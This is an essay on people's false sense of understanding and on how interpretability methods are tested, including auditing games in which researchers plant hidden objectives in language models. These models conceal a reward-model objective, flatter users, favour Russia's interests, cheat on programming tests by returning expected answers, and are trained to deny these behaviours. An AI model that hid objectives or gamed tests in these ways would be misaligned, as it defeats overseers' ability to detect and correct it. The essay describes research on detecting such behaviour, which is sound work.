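*Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry* (Galantucci and Roberts, 2014) counted how many people noticed when their conversation was crossed with another. Pairs of students chatted by instant message for 15 minutes about a cartoon of five famous people. Half the pairs looked for differences in colour between their two copies, and the other half discussed which of the five they would like to spend a day with. While each pair chatted, another pair discussed a different cartoon, and neither pair knew that the other existed. The software swapped partners between the two pairs four times, for 30 seconds each, but all messages still appeared under the name "Partner". One student asked about a blonde woman in the picture and got a reply about a butterfly.

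The researchers had described a mix-up of this kind to 20 students and professors, all of whom expected people to notice it. After the chat, they told the participants that half of them had received messages meant for someone else, and offered $3 for correctly guessing whether they were in that half. In fact, all 40 had received such messages. The researchers excluded six students whose answers contradicted each other. Thirteen of the remaining 34 (38%) thought that all the messages they received had come from their partner.

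Some of the 13 students who missed the crossing might have had nothing to notice, since a stray message can happen to fit the conversation. The researchers therefore gave the transcripts to judges, who misclassified only five of the 40 crossed conversations. When they excluded the conversations without an obvious sign of crossing, eight of the remaining 26 students (31%) had still missed it.

The true share was probably higher, because some students who said yes may have been guessing. In a comparison group of 20 students whose conversations had not been crossed, six (30%) wrongly said they had been. Of the 40 students with crossed conversations, before any exclusions, 26 (65%) said so. Suppose a share $q$ of them really noticed, and the others said yes as often as the comparison group did. Then

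$$q + 0.30(1-q) = 0.65 \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 0.5$$

This is a rough estimate from small groups, but it suggests that only about half of the students noticed.

The judges did much better with the same messages. They had no cartoon to discuss and no time limit, and they also knew what kind of error to look for. The students heard about the possible crossing only after they had finished chatting, when they had to rely on memory.

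A crossed message might be blatantly wrong or only slightly odd, so in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016) planted their own messages, replacing one from each student in each chat. Some replacements mentioned a famous person who was not in the picture, such as Oprah. In others, a man appeared to call himself a woman, or a woman a man. Of the 68 students who gave consistent answers, 26 (38%) failed to notice. The researchers then told everyone that one message was fake and showed them the transcript, but 11 of the 39 students who looked for the message about the absent celebrity still failed to get within three lines of it. One student had correctly guessed that he had received a fake message, but only because his partner had mentioned watching *Inglourious Basterds*.

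People did no better face to face. Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech*, had 30 students talk to someone secretly working for the researchers. At least eight minutes into the conversation, this person clearly said "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the linguist Noam Chomsky's example of a grammatical sentence that means nothing. When asked a minute or so later, 20 of the 30 students said they had heard no nonsensical sentence, and rated their confidence at 8.8 out of 10 on average. Of the ten who said they had heard one, only one could pick it out from a list of 21. The researchers think the other nine had forgotten it, though some of the nine may have been guessing.

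The students had been debating questions like whether they would rather live in a tree or a cave, so they might have taken a strange remark as a joke. They also had little reason to spoil a friendly chat by questioning it. None of these experiments measured what people thought the odd message meant, so the experiments show that people let incoherence pass but don't establish that they misunderstood the message. The results are still relevant to noticing misunderstandings, because many of the students carried on after something unusual appeared.

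### Speakers and listeners who both think it worked

People can also misread a coherent remark. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, gave speakers ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", and told them which meaning to convey. The listener chose a meaning, and the speaker guessed whether the listener had got it right. Forty pairs each did this for 16 sentences.

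*Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on this research, reports that speakers thought they had been understood 72% of the time, but listeners had understood only 61% of the time. Speakers thought they had been understood in 46% of the cases where the listener misunderstood, and doubted it in only 12% of the cases where the listener understood. So in about 18% of all cases ($0.39 \times 0.46$) the speaker wrongly believed that the listener had understood, which means that speakers who believed they had been understood were wrong about one time in four. The student newspaper Chicago Maroon put this error rate at 46%, which doesn't fit the other figures.

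Keysar and Henly also played recordings of the speakers to 37 other people who knew the intended meanings. These overhearers guessed that listeners had understood in 56% of cases, slightly below the true rate, so knowing the intended meaning was not enough to make people overconfident. Keysar suggested that speakers know which pauses and stresses they used to make themselves clear, and overestimate how much these help. If the same is true of writing, the researcher who wrote "detects legal text" is a poor judge of whether it is clear, and a colleague who already knows what she meant might judge better.

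The speakers in this experiment had to read out sentences they would not have chosen, without context that might have made the meaning clear. But they knew that every sentence was ambiguous, which should have made them more cautious than people usually are.

Listeners overestimate their own understanding too. Lau and colleagues (2022), in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, had 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers sit back to back. One said an ambiguous phrase, such as "What have you been up to?", and the other chose from four possible meanings, including suspicion of infidelity and ordinary curiosity. Listeners were right 44% of the time but thought they were right 85% of the time. Speakers thought listeners were right 70% of the time. In 61% of cases, both people believed the listener had understood, and in 48% of those cases they were wrong. Neither would then have had a reason to start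 a repair.

The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. The Americans were right 35% of the time, better than the 25% expected from guessing, but they thought they were right 65% of the time.

In *Can Italians Understand Spanish*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) found that people who know part of a language are worse at telling when they have understood it. Their experiments used the Northern Jiangsu dialect, which is related to Mandarin. They used 12 sentences with four possible meanings each, and showed every listener a translation before playing the recording.

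| Listeners' native language | Language of the recording | Correct answers | Answers listeners thought were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Northern Jiangsu dialect | 26% | 54% |
| Italian | Spanish | 40% | 80% |
| Mandarin | Spanish | 32% | 77% |
| Mandarin | Northern Jiangsu dialect | 30% | 83% |
| Spanish | Spanish | 42% | 89% |

Italians understood the Spanish speakers better than the Chinese ones, but their confidence rose even more than their accuracy. People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks, since a low score leaves more room to guess too high than too low. This tendency may explain part of the gap in every row, but it cannot explain why the Italians overestimated themselves more on the easier task. Feature labels are normally written in a language the reader knows well and use ordinary words like "legal". If the pattern carries over, such words increase readers'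 confidence in an explanation more than their understanding of it.

In *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication*, Keysar (2008) attributes many misunderstandings to people's habit of interpreting remarks from their own point of view. In a Jerusalem bookshop, his wife, who knew no Hebrew, pointed to a table of texts for the Passover meal and asked whether the meal would be all in Hebrew. He said "Of course" and went on looking around, not realising she meant that they should buy an English copy. In his experiments, a speaker across the table asked participants to move objects such as "the small truck", and about 80% of adults at least once chose an object they knew the speaker couldn't see. Chinese students who took a similar test in Mandarin almost never did, so the habit may depend partly on culture.

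People have some sense of when communication has failed. In *Are people sensitive to problems in communication*, partners took turns describing and identifying shapes over 72 trials. Those identifying the shapes were less confident on the trials that went wrong. Trials on which one partner queried what the other had said were also less successful, as one would expect if people tend to ask when there is a real problem. Lau and colleagues also found a link between listeners' confidence and their accuracy, but it was weak, with an average correlation of 0.17. They allowed no questions or feedback, so their results apply most directly to one-way communication, such as emails, lectures and database labels.

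### Trying to explain

Participants in these experiments did not have to show what they had understood until the researchers asked. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Each student then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices worked and re-rated their original understanding. They then answered a question that required the knowledge, such as how to pick a cylinder lock, and gave another rating.

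People rated their understanding of how devices work lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this effect the illusion of explanatory depth. Their first study used only 16 graduate students at Yale, but the effect also appeared among undergraduates there and at a less selective university. It was much weaker for film plots, so being tested did not simply make people more modest. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people see a device's parts, know what it does, and mistake this for knowing how it works. A reader could easily make the same mistake about a feature labelled "detects legal text", since the label describes what the feature does.

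A lower rating still only reflects how well people feel they understand something. Rebecca Lawson's *The Science of Cycology* (2006) compared people's ideas about bicycles with actual bicycles, which anyone can check by looking at one. Many people made serious mistakes, such as running the chain around both wheels. Experienced cyclists made fewer mistakes but still made some.

Another criticism is about why the ratings fall. Johnson, Murphy and Messer found in 2016 that people who briefly considered how well they could explain something, without explaining it, lowered their ratings nearly as much as people who wrote a full explanation. So the drop may come partly from thinking about a higher standard, and doesn't necessarily mean that someone has found a particular gap. The wider effects of the illusion are also uncertain. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that explaining how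 a political policy works made people's opinions less extreme as well as lowering their ratings. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated these experiments with larger samples in 2021, the ratings fell again but the opinions did not change.

Writing an explanation works best at exposing a false sense of understanding when the writer reaches a step he can't fill in and realises that he doesn't understand. Someone with a complete but wrong explanation may never get stuck. The colleague could write a fluent account of how the feature recognises people asking for legal advice, and feel more confident afterwards. Someone who knows what the label meant would have to read his account to find the mistake.

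### Asking for it back

A listener's question can make a speaker explain herself again. Patrick Healey and colleagues study this by secretly altering live text chats. In some earlier experiments, they inserted clarification requests that seemed to come from the other person. In *Running Repairs* (2018), pairs of people described positions in a maze to each other while software changed some of the replies. It replaced specific queries, such as "on the left?", with vague ones, such as "huh?", so that the trouble looked more serious than it was. In another version of the experiment, it weakened "okay" to something like "umm".

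Pairs who saw the vaguer queries settled sooner on abstract and systematic ways of describing positions, such as counting rows and columns. Weakening the signs of agreement had no significant effect. Signs of trouble apparently helped people converge on similar descriptions more than signs of understanding did. However, the experiment measured how people described the maze, and two people can use the same coordinate system while counting from different corners.

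Lau and colleagues describe a study of hospital interns handing over patients at the end of their shifts. Afterwards, researchers asked both the departing and the incoming intern for the most important information about each patient. For 60% of patients, the incoming intern did not pick out the point that the departing intern considered most important. Both thought the handover had gone well. They had been free to ask each other questions, but that opportunity is not enough if neither person sees a need to ask.

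Clinicians can use a method called teach-back even when neither they nor the patient suspects a misunderstanding. After giving instructions, the clinician asks the patient to say in his own words what he is going to do. If she told him to take one tablet twice a day and he says he will take two tablets every morning, she explains again and asks again. Teach-back does deliberately what Tom did by accident when he mentioned his niece's swimming. The clinician doesn't need a list of the ways patients misread prescriptions, but she does need to know the right dose.

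In 2016, Ha Dinh, Bonner and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of teach-back for people with chronic diseases. Four studies reported that patients knew more about their disease. Five found fewer hospital admissions or readmissions, but the differences were not always statistically significant. The one study that measured quality of life in heart failure patients found no improvement. The evidence that teach-back improves knowledge is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves health. This is unsurprising because patients can know what to do and still not do it. Patients may also repeat the right words without understanding them, so clinicians ask them to explain in their own words or to demonstrate with the tablets.

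The researcher could use teach-back to check how her colleague understood "legal text", but not to check what the feature responds to, because she doesn't know that herself.

People can nod along, chat smoothly and feel confident when they have misunderstood, so these are weak evidence of understanding. A restatement or a step-by-step explanation is stronger evidence if someone can check the restatement against what the speaker meant, or the explanation against the thing it explains.

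### Feeling that one understands an AI model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth among people reading explanations of an AI model. The explanations came from SHAP, a common method that shows how much each piece of information about a case pushed the model's prediction up or down. Each explanation covers only one prediction, so readers have to work out how the model behaves in general from several cases. Forty people without technical training did this with a researcher present, and 107 crowd workers did it online. In both studies, people rated their understanding lower after the researchers had examined it.

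Much the same happened with zips and locks. Readers had seen the parts of each decision and felt they knew the whole model. The study tested one kind of explanation in one interface, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for explanations written as ordinary text.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read language models' answers to exam-style questions, together with the models' explanations, and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could compare these estimates with the models' real accuracy, which people generally overestimated. Longer explanations made participants more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, as measured by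 its internal probabilities, people judged the answers more accurately.

The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, and people's confidence may be better justified with newer ones. The effect of length may hold for longer because it is a finding about readers. The participants judged whether an answer was right, which someone can do well without knowing how the model reached it.

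## Testing explanation methods on models whose workings are known or already described

When researchers don't know how an AI model works, they can test an explanation method on another model whose workings they do know, and count the mistakes. Galantucci and Roberts did much the same with conversations: they had crossed the conversations themselves, so they could count the students who didn't notice. Researchers who test a method this way then have to argue that it would do about as well on the model they care about.

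Some researchers test explanation methods on models they have built to work in a known way. Others use models whose workings experts have already described in detail in published work. In both cases, researchers can identify a wrong explanation by comparing it with what is known or described, although a published description may itself be mistaken.

### Importance scores for computer-drawn birds

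Miró-Nicolau and colleagues test methods that score how much each part of an input influenced a prediction. They get the correct scores by removing a part and measuring how much the model's output changes. To keep the altered inputs realistic, they start from FunnyBirds, an existing collection of computer-drawn birds built from separate parts such as beaks, tails and wings. Removing the wings reveals the background behind them. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is similar to images the model was trained on.

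The team reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes. They also turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre. For data in tables, they used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and trained a network to say whether

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6$$

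The team measured importance on the trained network by lowering one feature by one step and recording the change in output. Going by the weights, the first feature should matter four times as much as the third, but the weights may not reflect the features' actual effects. A sine curve flattens towards its top, so a feature already close to 1 has little effect, and the network may not have learned the formula exactly.

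They tested nine methods, though not every method on every kind of data. The figures below show how much each method's scores overlapped with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.38 | LIME, 0.29 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.52 | KernelSHAP, 0.01 |
| Tables | Gradient, 0.98 | LIME, 0.56 |

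Gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input value. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are related methods that compare the input with a blank one. LIME alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the results, RISE hides random parts of the input, and KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP. The ranking also depends on the measure. On a different measure, LIME scored 0.93 for silhouettes, where random scores would get 0.5, because it had at least separated the bird from the background.

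Gradient's near-perfect result on tables is less impressive than it looks, because its calculation is almost the same as the one that produced the correct answers. Those answers came from lowering a feature by 0.01, and Gradient calculates the effect of an even smaller change. Integrated Gradients measures how much each feature contributes to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output when every feature is zero. This is also a reasonable definition of "importance", but it gives different numbers.

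Removing one part at a time can also produce a misleading answer key. If the beak and the tail were each enough to identify a species, removing either one alone would change nothing, so the key would give both a score of zero. An explanation that credited both would then score lower. The framework measures how well a method matches one definition of importance, and people who prefer another definition would need a different key.

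### Networks built around a known circuit

Importance scores show which parts of an input mattered, but not what the network did with them. To test explanations of the mechanism, researchers need a network whose mechanism they know. *Tracr* (2023) describes a program that builds one by converting a short algorithm, written in readable code, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers can then see whether a method for finding circuits leaves out a component that the algorithm uses.

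Nobody can write out a full language model as code, and the paper concedes that researchers will probably never compile one in Tracr. It also warns that compiled networks are unrealistic. They are tidier than trained ones, so a method that does well on them might fail on a trained network.

*InterpBench* (2024) tries to make the test more realistic by training networks instead of compiling them. It trains 85 transformers so that particular components play the same roles as those in circuits from Tracr. Another network learned a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2, an early language model. That circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". InterpBench's IOI network has only six layers, so it is far smaller than the models people most want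 to explain.

The intended circuit may not be the only one that works, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR. If a method returns a different circuit, researchers would have to run that circuit before counting it as a mistake.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and challenge investigators to find it. They usually score an explanation method by how much it improves the investigators' chances of success, according to *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The correct answer is a description of the quirk, so researchers can use the game to test methods on large language models whose circuits nobody knows.

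In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from a reward model, the system that scores its answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four human teams played a game in which they tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded. The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, but a game with one model and four teams can't show how much each technique contributed. The teams also couldn't play again once they knew the answer.

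Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on invented documents that describe it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging disclosure gave 56 models.

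The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The team ran this 16 times for each model and each tool.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. None of the three most successful tools examined the target model's internals. The best, at 58.0%, used a helper model to write many passages of plain text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. The next two, at 53.2% and 51.6%, had the target write the user's side of the conversation or continue an answer that someone else had begun.

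Tools that read or change activations gave mixed results. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. They did help with particular behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs using chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. (Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in text, have also helped in auditing games.)

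A game of this kind tests the tool and its user together. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other runs, the tool misled the investigator. When the researchers altered activations to make models more honest, the models often admitted to misbehaviour that nobody had planted, and the investigator followed these false leads. The final success rate doesn't distinguish a bad explanation from a good one that the investigator failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues could tell them apart only by reading the runs and comparing them with what they had planted.

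The answer key for these models is also incomplete. They are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which had quirks before anyone planted anything, and an investigator who correctly reports one of those gets no credit. Researchers can check whether an investigator found the planted behaviour, but other behaviours the investigator reported may also be real.

### Borrowing an answer from experts

Researchers have spent months studying some models and have published explanations of them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI research agent could reproduce such explanations. It used six studies of circuits, including two of the IOI task. Most of the components in these circuits were attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. The original researchers had sorted each circuit's components into groups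 and described what each group did.

The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components but not their functions. It studied each one separately, proposing three to five hypotheses at a time and designing experiments to test them. For instance, it could check which words a head drew on, or replace a component's output with that component's output on a different sentence. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component, including experiments. Claude then grouped the components by function.

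The researchers scored the results in three ways. GPT-5 acted as judge for the first two.

- For each component, the judge read the agent's description and picked the expert description that fitted it best. The score is the share of components matched to the right group.
- The judge did the same with the agent's description of each group. The score is the share of components in the group that belong to the expert group it picked, averaged over all the agent's groups.
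- The last score ignores the descriptions. It pairs the agent's groups with the experts' groups in whatever way makes them overlap most, and counts the components that end up in the right place.

The agent did fairly well but usually fell short of a perfect match. A simpler system, in which Claude read a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one go, did about as well. Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust the comparison.

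The experts' explanations were sometimes doubtful. One study had called a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it mainly draws on the token (a word or part of a word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label could still be right for sentences from the IOI task, which the original study examined. But an agent that described the head more accurately across all kinds of text would have lost marks for disagreeing with the experts.

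Claude also already knew one of the answers. When the researchers asked it about the IOI circuit in GPT-2 without giving it any experimental results, it listed the groups, their functions and many of the individual heads. GPT-5, the judge, remembered some of it too. This wasn't obvious from the agent's work, because Claude never said that it recognised the task, mostly used different terms from the published ones, and still made mistakes. For another task, Claude could guess something close to the published algorithm from the type of problem alone.

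To find out whether Claude was using the evidence at all, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. If $\alpha$ is the proportion of shuffled data, each result became

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Accuracy on the IOI task dropped substantially once $\alpha$ rose above 0.7, so Claude wasn't relying only on memory. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, which may be because Claude filled in missing information from memory or because it recognised the pattern despite the noise.

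Comparing only the final explanations also ignores how the system reached them. In one experiment, the agent replaced the people in an IOI sentence with "the company and the client" to test whether a head depended on human names. The simpler system couldn't run such a test, but it would get the same score for the same description. An explanation that has survived an attempt to refute it deserves more trust than an identically worded lucky guess.

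### Swapping components to see if they do the same job

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't need the experts. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model's output. The researchers can therefore test a grouping by swapping heads within the same group and measuring how much the output changes.

They make two separate swaps for each pair of heads. One exchanges the key and query weights (KQ), which determine the positions a head draws on. The other exchanges the value and output weights (OV), which determine what information it passes along. After each swap, the researchers compare the model's probabilities for the next word with the original ones, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The distance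 between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

The researchers ran the swaps on 40 examples for each task, then gave each grouping a silhouette score. For a single head, let $a$ be its average distance from the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

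$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for the whole grouping is the average over all heads. If $a$ is 0.20 and $b$ is 0.25, for example, the head scores 0.2. A score near 1 means that the groups are tight and well separated, and a negative score means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

The results cover five of the six tasks. The last column is a rank correlation, which shows whether the groupings with better silhouette scores were also closer to the experts' groupings. It is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated.

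| Task | Experts | Agent (average) | Agent (best run) | Random groups | Correlation with agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.74 |
| IOI in Pythia | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | −0.24 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | −0.18 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.28 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 | 0.38 |

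The experts' groups always score higher than random ones, so the measure detects something that people had found by other means. But the experts' scores are still low, and barely above zero for coloured objects. The correlation is strong for IOI in GPT-2 and absent for IOI in Pythia. Pythia is also the model with the doubtful "previous-token head", so the experts' grouping may be at fault there, but the measure may be instead, and the scores alone don't show which.

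Swapping two heads can make different heads look alike or similar heads look different. If the two heads hardly affect the output on these 40 examples, exchanging them will change little, even if they do different things. Two heads that do the same thing may sit in different layers and receive their information in different forms, so that neither works in the other's place.

The measure also does not assess the descriptions. It depends only on which heads are in which group, so a correct group would get the same score whether it was labelled "copies the right name" or "detects legal text". Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept. It could help a researcher choose between several runs of an agent, but she would still need another way to check the agent's explanation of what each group does.

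### From built models to natural ones

Testing a method on a model built to have known workings is useful only if the method works about as well on ordinarily trained models. Hui and Walter made a similar assumption, that each medical test was equally accurate in both populations. If planted behaviours leave stronger signs in a model's activations than natural ones do, a method's success rate in auditing games will overstate how well it works on ordinarily trained models.

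Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that planted behaviours often leave strong signs. They studied 33 models that had received extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on random web text, and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the model's activations as it generated text, it wrote about the subject of its extra training. One model had acquired a preference for cats from a training set of only numbers. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

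They gave these results to an AI investigator, which could also send five prompts to each model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind. Minder and colleagues think the narrowly trained models overfit. If every training text is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes regardless of the input.

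This suggests an easy remedy, mixing unrelated text into the training. Minder and colleagues found that adding even a tenth as much unrelated text greatly reduced the traces, although some models then learned the false facts less well. So a behaviour might be harder to find simply because the model shows it less often.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated these two effects. They planted three harmless quirks in small language models: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They trained each quirk in with each of seven methods, and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often. If only the strength of the behaviour mattered, each quirk should have been about equally easy to find whichever method they used.

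The quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers had worked them into the data for one of the model's normal training stages, which is probably closer to how natural quirks arise. Training a second model on the first one's answers made them harder still. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but 16.3% of the time in the models that had learned from them. Using a different set of texts to teach the submarine quirk also changed the results. Mixing in unrelated text, which had worked for Minder and colleagues, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk substantially harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in the other four.

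These models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that a method's success rate can differ greatly between two models that behave alike. If the success rate doesn't carry over from one model built for testing to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a model that wasn't built for testing. The methods also did best when they could compare a model with its version from before the quirk was added, but many real models have no obvious earlier version to compare.

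Karvonen and colleagues found that such tools gave no help with natural behaviours, and suggest that explaining these may also be a different task from finding planted ones. One planted model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. An investigator can find the word by looking for concepts that are active in the model but appear nowhere in the conversation. Suppose instead that an ordinary model gives unusually stern advice because the user wrote in numbered clauses. The clauses are in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. The investigator has to work out that they caused the stern advice, but a tool that lists the concepts in an activation may show both "numbered clauses" and "stern tone" without connecting them.

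A method that fails on a planted quirk is unlikely to do better with subtler natural ones, so auditing games are good for identifying weak methods. Failure on a compiled network is weaker evidence, since a method designed for the tangled activations of trained models might fail because the network is too tidy. Success is harder to interpret in either case. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models built in many different ways, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which way comes closest to future models. A method that succeeds on all of them deserves more trust, but natural behaviours could still be harder to find than any that researchers have planted.

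## Checking a description of an activation by rebuilding the activation from it

An auditing game needs a planted answer for every model it covers. Researchers can also train a language model on many small questions about activations that they can already answer, then ask it questions whose answers nobody knows. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this with about a million training examples.

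### Training on questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a copy of the target model (the model under study) with extra training. A researcher runs the target on a text, records some of its activations, and writes a question about them in English. The oracle's prompt contains the question and a row of placeholder tokens. At an early layer, software rescales each recorded activation and adds it to the oracle's own activation at one of the placeholders. The oracle never receives the original text.

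Some training examples came from conversations in which the assistant was told to act a certain way, such as like a pirate. For these, the oracle had to answer a question about the assistant's tone or personality. Others were yes-or-no questions about texts with known labels, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the passage that produced the activations.

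Researchers know all these answers because they have the texts and the instructions. They don't know what the target suspects or plans, so they can't write training questions about that. The training data therefore leave out the questions that matter most, and anyone who asks an oracle about suspicions or plans has to hope that it generalises from questions about texts.

Karvonen and colleagues found that some of the skill carries over. They used 20 models, each trained to give hints about one secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. But it often gave an answer when it had little information, and its wording didn't show how reliable the answer was.

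### Does an oracle's confidence match its accuracy?

A confidence score is calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested five ways of getting such a score, using the secret-word task and oracles for four models. They collected 6,000 answers for each oracle and method. Since the target never writes its word, an oracle without the activations could not get more than one answer in twenty right.

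The simplest method was to ask the oracle how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100. Another used the probability the oracle assigned to its answer. A third asked the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The researchers also measured the probability the oracle assigned to five labels, from "very low" to "very high", without letting it write freely. In the last method, forced choice, they gave the oracle the 20 possible words and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

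Each separation score below is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless method scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Target model | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | Separation, written number | Separation, agreement of 20 | Separation, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
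| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence numbers the oracles wrote were not a useful guide to whether their answers were right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right 22% of the time. The one for Qwen3.6-27B wrote higher numbers on average when it was wrong. The probabilities of the five labels did separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent, so they contain information about the oracle's reliability that the written number doesn't.

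Forced choice did best because most wrong answers in free text were words like "secret" or "password", which aren't among the 20 candidates. In a third to a half of those cases, forced choice found the right word. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates, so Torrielli and colleagues recommend the agreement method instead. But an oracle that makes the same mistake every time will still appear certain. Showing that any of these scores is calibrated requires questions with known answers, and a score that works for secret words might not work for suspicions.

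### A description that has to be good enough to rebuild from

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that needs no questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into text and then back into an activation. If the second activation is close to the first, the text must have carried most of the information in the first.

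The verbaliser, which writes the description, starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted where the numbers for one word would normally be. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives only the description, and a final calculation converts its own last activation into an estimate of the original.

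If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one, training tries to reduce the average squared distance between them, $\mathbb{E}\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Someone who ignored the description and always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect rebuilding scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.70$.

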